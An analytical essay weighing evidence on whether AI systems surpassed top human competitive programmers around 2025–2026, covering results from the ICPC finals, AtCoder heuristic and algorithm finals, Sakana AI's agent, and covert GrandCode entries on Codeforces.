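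Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human*, quotes a description of the conditions that lists "identical hidden test cases, time limits, memory constraints, hardware specifications". The hardware specifications can only be those of the machines that ran the submitted programs, because the models that wrote the programs needed far more computing power than a contestant's computer has.

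Google ran Gemini remotely under ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers, and started it ten minutes after the students. According to Lin and Cheng, the ICPC confirmed that the judge had accepted the solutions, but it did not examine Google's system, procedures or underlying model.

Neither company specified in its announcement whether the ICPC applied the usual 20-minute penalty for rejected attempts. For OpenAI, eight rejections would add 160 minutes but not change its rank, because time only breaks ties. The penalties could in principle matter for Gemini, which tied with Tokyo on ten problems. A commenter on the Codeforces post counted 17 Gemini submissions, so at most seven rejections could incur penalties. Even if Google's total of 677 minutes excluded both these penalties and the late start, adding 140 minutes for the penalties and ten minutes per problem for the late start would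 give 917, still about 200 minutes ahead of Tokyo.

### The case that the forecast came true

An OpenAI system achieved a perfect score on new problems in one of the world's leading programming contests almost four months before Altman's deadline, and no human team matched it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the performance "would have placed first in the world".

A commenter on the Codeforces post wrote that, as far as they knew, this was the first major competitive programming event at which AI had outperformed every human present. OpenAI's systems had come close twice that summer, finishing behind five students at the IOI and one person at an AtCoder heuristic final. Romero called the Baku result a "clean victory" for AI and a breakthrough, because until then at least a few people had been better at coding.

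GPT-5's contribution strengthens the case because the model was already on sale and had no special training for the contest, yet it wrote correct programs for as many problems as the winning team solved. If neither model had solved the last problem, OpenAI would have tied with St. Petersburg on 11, and time would have broken the tie. OpenAI would have had no penalties and would have come first unless it averaged more than 134 minutes per problem.

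The result meets the looser test of winning at least one elite contest. However, Altman's forecast most naturally referred to a Codeforces-style ranking, and a team contest does not produce that kind of rating. Romero himself thought that at least a few dozen people were still ahead of the top models on Codeforces. Lin and Cheng wrote that a similar version of Deep Think had performed as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals, but they did not claim that it ranked first.

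### Student teams as opponents

The ICPC is for students, so many of the best individual programmers did not compete in Baku. OpenAI's system beat the teams there, but that doesn't show it would have beaten the Codeforces leader.

A team may be a harder opponent than an individual, because three strong students can split up the problems according to their strengths and check one another's ideas. Romero also thought the ICPC resembles real work more than individual contests do because it requires teamwork. But he wondered whether coordination holds people back, making a team less than the sum of its members.

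Sharing a computer holds the student teams back, because only one student can type or test a program at a time, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once. A Codeforces commenter suggested that OpenAI had run a separate copy of its system on each problem, which would explain why its submissions came so close together. The St. Petersburg team was still solving problems in the last minutes and never submitted anything for C, so more time or a second computer might have helped it. It probably still would not have matched Gemini's early pace, but it finished only one problem behind OpenAI.

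The problems may also have suited AI. The commenter who called the result a first suspected that ICPC problems have an "AI-friendly" flavour, and El-Kishky said that some problems were hard for people but not for AI, and vice versa. Gemini's results fit this, since it solved the one problem that defeated every team but missed two that teams had solved. OpenAI's record fits too, since the same models did not come first at the IOI a month earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The ICPC's all-or-nothing scoring, different opponents and luck could also explain OpenAI's better result in Baku.

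A perfect score shows that the system was good enough for these 12 problems, but not how it would do on harder ones or against someone else who solved all 12. An enthusiastic commenter on Codeforces offered to bet $100 that within a year AI would beat tourist, one of the site's top competitors, in three out of ten Division 1 rounds. By the Elo formula, a contestant who does that is about 150 points weaker than tourist, so even this commenter was not predicting that AI would dominate the best individuals.

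### Computing power and the number of candidates

Neither company disclosed how much computing power it used. OpenAI also did not say how many programs its models wrote before the experimental model picked one. Google declined to give a figure and confirmed only that Gemini had used more computing power than was available to its $250-a-month subscribers, according to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, which is not an ideal source. Lin and Cheng say that those subscribers could use only a "lightweight version" of the system.

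As at the IOI, this weakens any comparison of skill under equal conditions but matters less for a forecast about rank.

OpenAI's system solved 11 problems with its first submission, so it must have chosen the correct program for each without help from the judge. That is a large improvement on the 2024 olympiad, where OpenAI's system often failed to pick out its best programs. The small number of submissions also rules out the crudest kind of brute force. One competitor pointed out that the ICPC might set no limit on submissions, so a system could in theory make a million and use the verdicts to work out the hidden tests. Another replied that the judge reports only the type of failure, not which test caused it, and that OpenAI had needed very few attempts.

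The result doesn't mean that ordinary ChatGPT users had access to a world-class competitor. The system in Baku also used the experimental model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, to choose among GPT-5's programs. A Codeforces user complained that the public version had failed for more than 40 minutes to solve the opening problem of a recent Division 1 round.

### An unranked run

St. Petersburg remains the official 2025 champion, and both companies could say only where their systems would have placed. An AI system is not a university team and could not have entered the main contest, so the lack of a rank is not a serious objection in itself. The value of the comparison depends on whether the organisers controlled the runs well enough to make it fair.

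The organisers had some conflict of interest because AI companies were among their sponsors. A commenter in *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results*, a discussion started by pykello, noted that OpenAI and Huawei were the two Diamond Sponsors of the finals. In OpenAI's welcome note to the students, Pachocki predicted that AI would eventually solve even the hardest contest problems seen so far. Google's AI and cloud businesses also sponsor the ICPC, and NWERC's *Northwestern Europe Regional Contest 2026* lists them together as its Diamond Global Sponsor.

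Sponsorship could have affected the conditions the ICPC allowed, but it is very unlikely to have affected the automatic judging. Secret human help is harder to rule out, because OpenAI employs people who could have given it, including Pachocki, who once came second in the World Finals. There is no evidence that anyone did, and help from a few experts would not easily explain how Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes. OpenAI's run in Baku was also better controlled than its unsupervised online run at the IOI, because it took place on site with some oversight.

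### The postponed Dubai final

No World Finals has taken place since Baku, so as of early December 2026 the runs there are still the most recent AI results from a World Finals, and there is no later one to show whether the result was typical. The next, in Dubai, was due on 15–20 November 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* and an older ICPC page. The event's website now lists 4–9 April 2027, without giving a reason for the change.

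## Live optimisation contests on AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AI systems competed against students at the IOI and the ICPC World Finals, but in AtCoder's heuristic contests they faced some of the best individual programmers of any age, live and on the same problem. A human narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the World Tour Finals of July 2025, and OpenAI won the two-day final a year later. Between those finals, 17 days before Altman's deadline, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests.

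### The ten-hour match of July 2025

The 2025 final ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 16 July. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists a single problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning", with a time limit of two seconds. The program receives a grid with robots on it and a destination for each robot, and must bring the robots to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Each command moves one robot or a whole group one square in a chosen direction. Before the robots start, the program may sort them into groups and add walls to the grid.

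The walls are useful because they stop robots. Suppose one robot has to go three squares to the right and another five. Moving them separately takes eight commands. Moving them as a group takes five, but the first robot would end up two squares past its destination. A wall just beyond the destination stops it there while the other robot goes on. With many robots, a wall that helps one may block another, and a group that works well at first may work badly later. There are far too many combinations of walls, groups and commands to check them all, so contestants look for a good plan without knowing how far it is from the best one.

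The finalists could submit as often as every five minutes, or about 120 times in ten hours. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), AtCoder supplied identical hardware to everyone. That presumably does not include the computers that ran OpenAI's model, as at the ICPC.

OpenAI did not reveal which model it had entered. heise online described it as specially adapted and comparable to o3. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that the model worked for the full ten hours without human help. It started strongly, lost the lead around the middle and then regained it. Near the end, Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it. The model had led for most of the contest and might have won a somewhat shorter one.

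Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model. Psyho's lead, as a share of the model's score, was

(1,812,272,558,909 − 1,654,675,725,406) / 1,654,675,725,406 = 157,596,833,503 / 1,654,675,725,406 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 percent. Dividing by Psyho's score instead gives 8.7 percent. Neither figure measures how much better Psyho is at programming, because the points come from a formula that AtCoder chose for this problem, and another reasonable formula could have stretched or shrunk the gap. The ranking is easier to interpret. One person beat the model, and it beat all the other finalists, who numbered ten according to heise online and eleven according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

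Psyho had hardly slept during three days of competitions and described himself afterwards as "barely alive", so the margin may understate his ability when rested. Tiredness is a normal part of a long contest, though, and it counts in the AI's favour if the aim is to find out who wins.

The model's second place was still a large advance for OpenAI. A company spokesperson said that, as far as OpenAI knew, it was the first top-three finish by an AI in a leading coding or mathematics contest. The spokesperson also said that "models like o3" ranked among the top 100 in such contests. That does not match the 175th place that Altman and his colleagues had given o3 earlier in the year, though the phrase could include the internal model that Altman had ranked around 50th. OpenAI was not claiming to have reached first place, with five and a half months left before the deadline.

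OpenAI also entered only one of the finals' two divisions. According to Understanding AI, it stayed out of the Algorithm division because its models were not yet good enough. Even if its model had held on through the last part of the match, the result would have supported a claim to be the best at optimisation problems, but not at algorithm contests.

### Sakana AI's agent before its win

Sakana AI had worked with AtCoder on ALE-Bench, a collection of past heuristic problems for testing AI systems. It also entered its system, ALE-Agent, in live contests with AtCoder's permission, under the account name "fishylene". Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the first version, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system gave the model written advice about standard optimisation techniques and had it produce and refine many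 different programs.

This version came 154th in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 046 and 21st among more than 1,000 people in contest 047, on 18 May 2025. In the second contest, its program estimated the score of each candidate answer using the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often a rare event occurs, instead of calculating the score exactly. This let it try many more answers in the same time. The agent also widened the range of changes its program made to an answer. The improvements between its first and last programs raised it from 82nd place to 21st.

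Sakana AI attributed the result largely to the amount of work an agent can do in four hours. A person might revise a program a dozen times at most, while the agent could make about 100 revisions and generate hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. On ALE-Bench, leading models that kept revising one answer for four hours performed about as well as the median human contestant. Added advice and the large number of candidates raised ALE-Agent to the top 6.8 percent.

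But the agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, and it repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how long its code would take to run. It also kept refining parts of a program that hardly affected the score. It did much worse in two-week contests than in four-hour ones, and worse on problems that called for something other than simulated annealing. Above all, it was poor at working out what kind of algorithm a problem needed by running experiments and observing how the program behaved.

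### Apples and machines that make machines

Contest 058 took place on 14 December 2025 and lasted four hours. In the problem, a program spends apples on upgrading machines over 500 steps. Some machines produce apples, others build the machines that produce apples, and so on up a hierarchy. The program must decide which machines to upgrade and when, to finish with as many apples as possible.

A simplified version shows why the order matters. Suppose an apple machine costs 5 apples and produces one apple per step. A builder costs 50 apples and makes one new apple machine per step. With t steps left, the apple machine will produce t apples. The first machine from the builder will work for t − 1 steps, the next for t − 2, and so on, so that together they produce

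(t − 1) + (t − 2) + … + 1 = t(t − 1)/2

apples. With 100 steps left, the apple machine brings in 100 apples and the builder 4,950. With ten steps left, the apple machine brings in 10, twice its cost, while the builder brings in 45 and never pays for itself. A good plan buys builders early and apple machines late. The real problem has several families of machines and more levels, so the program also has to pick which families to invest in.

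A greedy method builds a plan one step at a time, always taking the option that looks best at that moment. It is fast, but the quality of the plan depends on the rule that decides what looks best. Suppose apple machines stay idle until the player buys a first upgrade. If the rule counts only the apples a purchase will add, a builder seems worthless, because the apple machines it makes would also be idle. Upgrading the apple machines may look unattractive too while there are few of them. The greedy method may then never begin an investment that would have earned a good return.

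ALE-Agent's program dealt with this using what Sakana AI calls "virtual power". When comparing purchases, the program assigned some value to machines that were not yet running. In the simplified version, the idle apple machines would count as producing a little, so the builder would look worth buying, and the upgrade that starts the machines could come later. The program also added randomness to its greedy method and varied its settings, which gave it a range of plans to start from. This helped because the best family of machines depended on the input.

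### From a first plan to a better one

The program then refined its plans with simulated annealing. Here a random change might alter one of the 500 steps or swap two of them, and the program keeps any change that adds apples. If a change costs d apples, a standard version of the method accepts it with probability

e^(−d/T)

where T is a number called the temperature, which the program lowers as it runs. At a temperature of 20, a change that costs 10 apples has a 61 percent chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 2, the chance is 0.7 percent. The program wanders freely at first and settles down later. Accepting some losses lets it leave a local optimum, a plan that no single small change can improve even though a very different plan would be much better.

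Small changes were not enough in this contest. Suppose a plan invests in one family of machines when another would produce far more apples. Moving a single purchase to the better family makes the plan worse, because the benefit comes only after most of the purchases have moved. If ten changes in a row each lose 10 apples, the chance of accepting all of them at a temperature of 20 is e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, and the program must also happen to propose the right ten.

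The organisers expected contestants to get around this in two stages. A program would first try many overall strategies quickly, using either a greedy method or beam search, which keeps several of the most promising partial plans at each step. It would then use simulated annealing to improve the details of the best plans.

ALE-Agent's program also began with a greedy plan and refined it, but it added three kinds of large change to the annealing. Each one discarded a big part of the plan and rebuilt it with the greedy method, so the program could switch to another family of machines in one move, without first accepting a series of worse plans. Sakana AI found that these changes contributed a great deal to the final score. The agent also made its simulation of the machines very fast by working out tables of values in advance and removing repeated calculations, which let the program try more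 changes before its time ran out.

The agent and the program it submitted both worked by trial and error. The program tried one production plan after another during its short running time. The agent tried one program after another over the four-hour contest, summarising what had worked and using those notes to write the next batch. Human contestants also use both kinds of trial and error, but they have to write and assess each new program themselves.

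### The win on 14 December

ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours. Its first submission put it at the top of the provisional ranking. It then competed for the lead with yosupo, a human contestant, and moved ahead for good about two and a half hours into the contest. It finished first, ahead of 804 people.

By this time the agent was using two newer models. Over the four hours it made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the models. That is far more than a human contestant spends on a contest, but most companies could easily afford it, and it is small compared with the cost of the hundreds of processors that Nvidia later used at the IOI.

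Sakana AI says the agent discovered a "novel algorithm" that did better than the organisers' intended solution. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, supports part of this. In a comment that Sakana AI published, he wrote that ALE-Agent had previously tended to choose solutions within the range the problem's author expected, and had placed highly through good implementation and tuning, especially in short contests. By his account, in contest 058 it found an approach the organisers had not foreseen. But Iwata added that yosupo, a human contestant, had also used very large changes to escape local optima. ALE-Agent's advantage seems to have come from rebuilding its plans in a greater variety of ways.

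Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, was more surprised. He works on optimisation professionally and is ranked 24th in the world in heuristic contests. Before the contest, he thought language models would struggle because a good greedy method for this problem required insight from experiments. Afterwards he read the agent's logs, found no sign of that insight, and judged that people had still done better on the greedy part. But the agent won by testing a vast number of promising variations and finding an annealing method he had not anticipated.

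AtCoder had banned some uses of generative AI for ordinary entrants in the series since June 2025, so the agent beat people working largely without AI. Its win is little evidence of how it would have done against an expert using the same models.

### First in one contest, 66th overall

Contest 058 was ALE-Agent's first win, but its overall record was much less impressive. Sakana AI calculated the agent's rating across all its contests as 2592, which would rank 66th among active users. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists the finalist eijirou with a rating of 3281.

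AtCoder's heuristic rating gives extra weight to a contestant's best performances, so a single excellent result may have lifted ALE-Agent to a generous 66th place. The rating also favours people who have entered many contests, because each one is another chance of an excellent result, and ALE-Agent had not been competing for long. Its earlier results came from weaker versions, including one that used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its rating partly reflects systems that Sakana AI had already replaced. The version that won in December may have been much better than 66th, but establishing that would have taken a series of contests with the same version.

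ALE-Agent came first in a live contest before the end of 2025, with no allowances for timing, though the field was open to anyone and included many people well below the level of the World Tour Finals. That makes it "number one" if the term means winning at least one serious contest, but not if it means topping a ranking, where it was 66th. Altman's forecast was also about OpenAI's own models and a Codeforces-style benchmark, so an agent that combined OpenAI's model with Google's inside another company's harness provides only indirect evidence about it.

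Sakana AI acknowledged that AI did not always match the best humans. It said it aimed to make the agent's results more consistent and to improve its performance in contests that last several days or longer.

### The two-day final of 2026

The next World Tour Finals, in July 2026, tested OpenAI for longer, with a single heuristic problem spread over two days. According to Understanding AI, the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans succeed. Sakana AI's results from a year earlier suggested that the extra time would also help humans. Its agent had done best in four-hour contests, where writing code quickly matters most, and worst in long ones, where people have time to study a problem and change their approach.

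The format also spared the finalists the exhaustion Psyho had suffered. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., so they could sleep without losing ground in the ranking. But the rule restricted only submissions, so OpenAI's agent could have used those ten hours to test new programs, unless OpenAI stopped it overnight.

The first prize rose from 500,000 yen in 2025 to 1,000,000 yen in 2026, and a human winner who beat the AI would also have received the "Humanity Prevails Award". The name echoed Psyho's words after the 2025 match: "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)"

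OpenAI's system won and nobody collected the award. Psyho wrote that the system had "completely demolished human competitors". A lead in points is as hard to interpret here as it was in 2025, so he described the gap in terms of time, telling Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. He stressed that this was hard to predict.

If "a few" means three, the humans would have needed about five days to produce what the AI had produced in two. This is one person's guess and could easily be off by a factor of two, but Psyho is unusually well placed to make it, because he beat OpenAI's previous entry and saw how much he could gain in the last hours of a long contest. His guess also suggests a much larger change than a move from second place to first. The best human was ahead after ten hours in 2025, whereas he estimated that the 2026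 finalists were days behind, on a problem meant to suit them.

OpenAI's system won the Algorithm division the following day, and the organisers gave the company two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each match.

### Many attempts or better ideas

Heuristic contests reward both insight and the number of things a contestant can try. A simple calculation shows how the second can make up for a shortage of the first. Suppose each revision by a skilled person has a 5 percent chance of producing a breakthrough, and each revision by an agent has only a 1 percent chance. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n revisions, if each has probability p, is

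1 − (1 − p)^n

Sakana AI's figures for a four-hour contest in May 2025 were 12 revisions for a person and 100 for the agent. As an invented example, if each revision had a 5 percent chance of working for the person and a 1 percent chance for the agent, the person would have a 46 percent chance of at least one success and the agent a 63 percent chance.

Nochide's reading of the logs from contest 058 is consistent with this. He thought that humans still reasoned more accurately, and that the agent won through more trial and error than any person could manage. Like the objection about computing power at the IOI, the objection that such a win does not make the AI a better programmer matters little for forecasts about rank.

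The line between the two is also less sharp than the calculation suggests. Attempts help only if some of them go in a promising direction, and ALE-Agent's improved when it drew lessons from earlier ones. In its notes, it compared the machines to investments that earn compound interest and observed that the initial strategy greatly affected the result, which a human expert would call insights. Sakana AI thinks this learning from its own results played an important part, along with the number of model calls and the built-in knowledge of standard techniques. The company has not yet separated their effects by running the agent with each one removed in turn.

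If the AI's only advantage were speed, that advantage should shrink in longer contests, because people would have time to try their best ideas and the AI's extra attempts would bring smaller gains. The 2025 match went roughly that way, with the model leading for most of the day and Psyho finishing ahead. In the 2026 final, the humans did not catch up even with two days, so OpenAI's newer system must either have had better ideas or have kept turning its attempts into progress for much longer. Understanding AI takes the first view, that current models find "impressive, elegant solutions" much faster than people do, and concludes that humans have probably had their last realistic chance of beating the best AI in a programming competition.

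### A sponsor in the contest

OpenAI sponsored both finals, which gave AtCoder a financial reason to keep one of the competitors happy. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) introduced the company as a sponsor and as the developer of the AI in the same sentence. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the 2026 event as sponsored by OpenAI.

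The most obvious way to favour a sponsor would be to choose a problem that suits its system. In 2026 the organisers reportedly chose one that was ill-suited to the sponsor's system, and they offered extra money to anyone who could beat it. In 2025 the sponsor lost. Automatic judging also leaves little room for generous marking, as it does at the IOI and the ICPC.

Sponsorship may have had more influence on which matches took place. An AI system can enter the finals only by special arrangement, so OpenAI could stay out of a division where it expected to do badly, as it may have done with the Algorithm division in 2025. The public also knows less about OpenAI's system than about Sakana AI's, whose logs, number of model calls and cost are public. The July 2025 model has no public name, so outsiders cannot run it on other heuristic problems to see whether second place was typical.

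## The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final

OpenAI entered AtCoder's Algorithm division the day after its heuristic win in July 2026. Of all the matches, this one was the closest to a direct test of whether an AI was the top competitive programmer. OpenAI faced 12 of the best individual competitors, with no age limit and no shared computer. The problems were new and had exact solutions, like the problems used to determine the Codeforces ranks that Altman quoted. AtCoder had announced the match, so a loss would have been public.

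OpenAI had sponsored this division a year earlier but had not competed in it. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) includes a greeting from the company but lists no match against an AI.

### The finalists and their problems

The highest-rated finalist was tourist, with 3797 on AtCoder's scale, according to AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026). ksun48 (3670), ecnerwala (3619) and jiangly (3607) followed. The 12 finalists' average rating was 3380. tourist and jiangly are the two competitors who had reached 4000 on Codeforces that spring. Another finalist, liuhengxi, is apparently the Hengxi Liu who won the 2025 informatics olympiad.

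Finalists qualified through the 2025 Grand Contests. A few top competitors were missing, including zhoukangyang, who had led the qualifying table in both previous seasons, but it would still be hard to assemble a much stronger group of twelve.

Some finalists had modest hopes. ksun48's stated aim was "Lose gracefully to LLMs", Kevin090228 wanted to solve at least one problem, and peti1234 hoped for a score above zero.

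The type of problem set in this division explains the last two answers. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model in the 2025 heuristic final, said the division is known for problems that take a lot of thought and relatively little code. The number-removal game that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 2025 is a very easy example. Writing code quickly gives a system little advantage on such problems.

The 2026 problems were also harder than the previous year's. The contest lasted seven hours instead of five, and the most valuable problems were worth 2,500 points instead of 2,000. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), the public copy of the contest, lists maroonrk as the author, who had also written the 2025 final. Psyho thought two of the five problems, D and E, were unusually hard even for AtCoder.

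### Seven hours in July

OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human, tour1st (a different person from tourist), scored 4,300. No human solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved A, B and D to reach 4,300. The table combines AtCoder's point values with The Decoder's account of the match.

| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | tour1st | Any other human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
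| A | 900 | solved early | solved | – |
| B | 900 | solved early | solved | – |
| C | 1,500 | solved early | not solved | none |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved | – |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved | none |

The system solved problems A, B and C, apparently within about an hour, but two hours into the contest it had made several failed attempts at D and E. No human contestant had solved more than one problem by then.

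Problem D decided the match, because with only A, B and C the system would have finished with 3,300 points and lost to tour1st by 1,000. Solving D took it to 5,800, and a human could then overtake it on points only by solving D, E and at least one other problem. The system then solved E too, and would still have won with any four of its five solutions.

Psyho took the system's long struggle with D as a sign that it had improved on earlier ones, which he thought found a correct solution either quickly or not at all. If he is right, extra time no longer favours humans as much as it did in the 2025 heuristic final.

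A single contest with five problems is a noisy way to rank people. tour1st had a rating of 3381, about average for the field, and a stated goal of "Reach Top 11", but finished ahead of tourist, who was rated 416 points higher. The AI's lead of 4,000 points is hard to explain by luck, though luck could have helped it too. tour1st solved every problem that any finalist solved, so the 12 finalists would have scored no more than 4,300 even if they had pooled their answers.

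### The system and its computing power

During the livestream, Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model and a small harness for increasing test-time compute, with no internet access. He called the model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. In Baku, OpenAI had relied on an experimental model that it did not plan to release, so the gap between the contest system and the public one was probably smaller this time. But GPT-5.6 customers did not necessarily get the harness or a similar amount of computation.

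Minaiev had expected the system to solve everything, but he found problems D and E much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had typically solved the whole set in under an hour. He attributed the difference to the new problems being harder. Leakage of the old problems into the training data could also have contributed.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many processors the system used, how many programs it wrote or what the run cost. Sakana AI, by contrast, reported a cost of about $1,300 for its December 2025 win. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, which covers heuristic contests, raises concerns about fairness when people contribute little and results depend mainly on computing resources.

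The usual reply is that the humans and the machine had the same time limit. A car that covers 100 metres in less time than a runner is faster, even though it burns petrol. As with the IOI and ICPC runs, this is a good reply if the question is who comes first.

The two sides did not necessarily do the same amount of work. With enough processors, a system can spend the full seven hours on each of the five problems, or 35 hours in all. AtCoder's five-minute penalty for a wrong submission matters only in a tie on points, so a system that can write many plausible programs loses no points if the judge rejects most of them. The humans had the same rule but far fewer programs to try. OpenAI hasn't said how much its system gained from either advantage.

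Extra hours alone would probably not have been enough. The 12 finalists had 84 hours between them and solved neither C nor E, although most presumably spent little of that time on E. The undisclosed cost matters more to the question of whether anyone without OpenAI's resources could have achieved the same result.

### What the match implies about the end of 2025

Altman's deadline had passed more than six months before the match. Minaiev said that six months earlier, OpenAI would not have been able to solve most of these problems.

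Six months before the final was January 2026, just after the deadline. A system that fails to solve "most" of five problems solves at most two. A and B would have earned 1,800 points, A and C 2,400, and C and D 4,000, all below tour1st's 4,300. Only D and E together were worth more, and a better system later spent hours on those two problems. If Minaiev was right, OpenAI's best system at the end of 2025 would almost certainly have lost this contest to a human.

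Minaiev's remark is the most direct evidence about OpenAI's internal systems at the deadline, but it is only one employee's comment on a livestream. "Six months" is a round number, and the models were improving so fast that a month or two could change the answer. Minaiev did not mention any test of an older system on the problems. OpenAI also benefits when its recent progress looks rapid, although the remark does not support its chief executive's forecast.

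Minaiev's remark is also about an exceptionally hard set of problems. A system that failed three of these five could still have won an easier contest, as OpenAI's did in Baku in September 2025, or reached a very high rating on Codeforces, where speed on the easier problems earns points. Minaiev was talking only about OpenAI, so his remark doesn't show what Google could have done.

### AtCoder's Grand Contests in 2025

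AtCoder's AI rules give an independent view of how good publicly available models were in 2025, because the site extended its AI ban whenever it decided that models had become good enough to spoil another contest series. In *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*, AtCoder said that models could now solve a significant portion of the easier problems in the upper division of its Regular Contests. The rules based on the state of AI in July 2025 covered those contests but not the Grand Contests, the hardest series (AtCoder, 2025).

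That exemption soon caused trouble at Grand Contest 073, held on 28 September 2025. The contest had four problems worth 700, 1,000, 1,400 and 1,700 points, and an AI solved the third. maroonrk (2025), who ran the series and wrote the problems, apologised to the contestants and explained that the exemption rested on the assumption that Grand Contests would not include problems an AI could solve alone. As far as maroonrk knew, only models on paid plans could solve the third problem, which made the contest unfair to contestants without access to them.

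maroonrk had tried to prevent this by giving the problems to GPT-5 Pro, one of OpenAI's strongest public models, until the account reached its query limit. The model failed every time. But maroonrk had changed the wording of the third problem late on, and tested the final version only twice. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts fails two attempts in a row 64 percent of the time, so the test could easily have missed one that contestants would succeed with. maroonrk did not think the change of wording was the main cause, however, and admitted to having been overconfident about finding good problems that AI could not solve.

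Nobody had broken a rule, so the results stood, but maroonrk announced that the series would ban AI in future. The results counted towards qualification for the 2026 final, so permitted AI use may have affected who qualified.

In early autumn 2025, public models could sometimes solve a hard Grand Contest problem, but they were well short of winning a contest. maroonrk reported no AI solution to the 1,700-point problem. The best internal systems were presumably stronger, though Minaiev's remark suggests that they were not yet ready for the final either.

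The result was closer at Meta's Hacker Cup (apparently the 2025 edition), an open contest with a separate track for AI systems. tourist won the human track with 71 points, and phpduke won the AI track with 70. A one-point gap doesn't prove much, and conditions may have differed between the tracks. The AI entry came from a single developer rather than a leading lab, which makes its score more surprising, and it is unclear how a stronger system would have done.

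### Live Codeforces rounds in 2026

AI systems may have beaten everyone on Codeforces before the AtCoder final. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported in *GrandCode* that their system came first in three live rounds, on 21, 28 and 29 March 2026. The team, from the company DeepReinforce, built GrandCode on Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model.

A small classifier first sorts each problem into one of five difficulty levels. For an easy problem, the main model writes a program directly. For a harder one, a second model proposes a conjecture, such as a simple formula for the answer, and the system compares it with the results of a slow but reliable program on small cases. If the results match, the main model receives the conjecture as a hint. Another component writes tests designed to break the candidate programs, and the system submits only a program that passes them all. On the hardest problems, the system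 also continues to train the main model by reinforcement learning during the contest, while the model works on the problem.

The tests seem to be good substitutes for the hidden ones. In a trial on 50 Codeforces problems, programs that passed a basic set of tests were correct for 42. Adding the tests designed to break programs raised this to 48, and using the judge's feedback on the last two brought it to 50.

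GrandCode's three wins are weaker evidence than they sound, because two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated contestants. The claim that it beat the best humans rests mainly on Round 1088, held on 28 March, which was the only one open to both divisions. GrandCode solved every problem in that round within the first 1 hour and 41 minutes of the two-and-a-half-hour contest.

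The team also entered without telling anyone, although Codeforces bans AI from rated rounds. To avoid attention, it held back its full set of solutions until the human contestants had almost finished. The account that submitted everything scored 15,008 in Round 1088, but would have scored 16,511 if the team had submitted each solution as soon as it was ready. The 16,511 figure leaves out some penalties for failed attempts, but the team reports that 15,008 was enough for first place. No organiser supervised the runs, so outsiders have only the team's word that nobody helped. The team used a different account for each round, so the results never combined into a single rating.

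Other people have been using AI on Codeforces without declaring it, which makes the human results harder to trust as well. A commenter on an April 2026 post by DNR guessed that more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 rounds were cheaters, even after the site had removed some. If that guess is even roughly right, a system's place in the live ranking is no longer a clear measure of how it compares with unaided people.

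By November 2026, leading models could quickly solve at least one problem that almost no one in a Division 1 round had solved. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes a test on a problem from a round held on 21 November. Of the 519 contestants, only the winner, Kevin114514, had solved it.

In the problem, two players each have a set of pieces of various sizes. On each turn, a player either passes or hits one of the opponent's pieces with one of their own. The smaller piece leaves the game, or both do if they are the same size. Whoever runs out of pieces first loses, and the program must work out who wins if both play perfectly.

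There are too many sequences of moves to try them all, so the solver needs a rule. If one player's largest piece is a 5 and the other's is a 4, nothing can remove the 5, so it can knock out the opposing pieces one by one. If both players have 5s but one has more, the other can trade 5s only until their own run out, and the first player still has at least one left. So the player with the larger top piece wins, or, if the top pieces are equal, the player with more of them. The hard case is when the players are tied on both.

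GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12 minutes and 31 seconds, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took 15 minutes and 32 seconds. Both programs used this rule and then handled the level cases. Kevin114514 submitted a correct solution almost 110 minutes into the contest, but comparing that time with the models' times isn't fair, because the humans had seven problems to solve and each model had one. Kevin114514 spent about 39 minutes on this problem after finishing an easier version of it.

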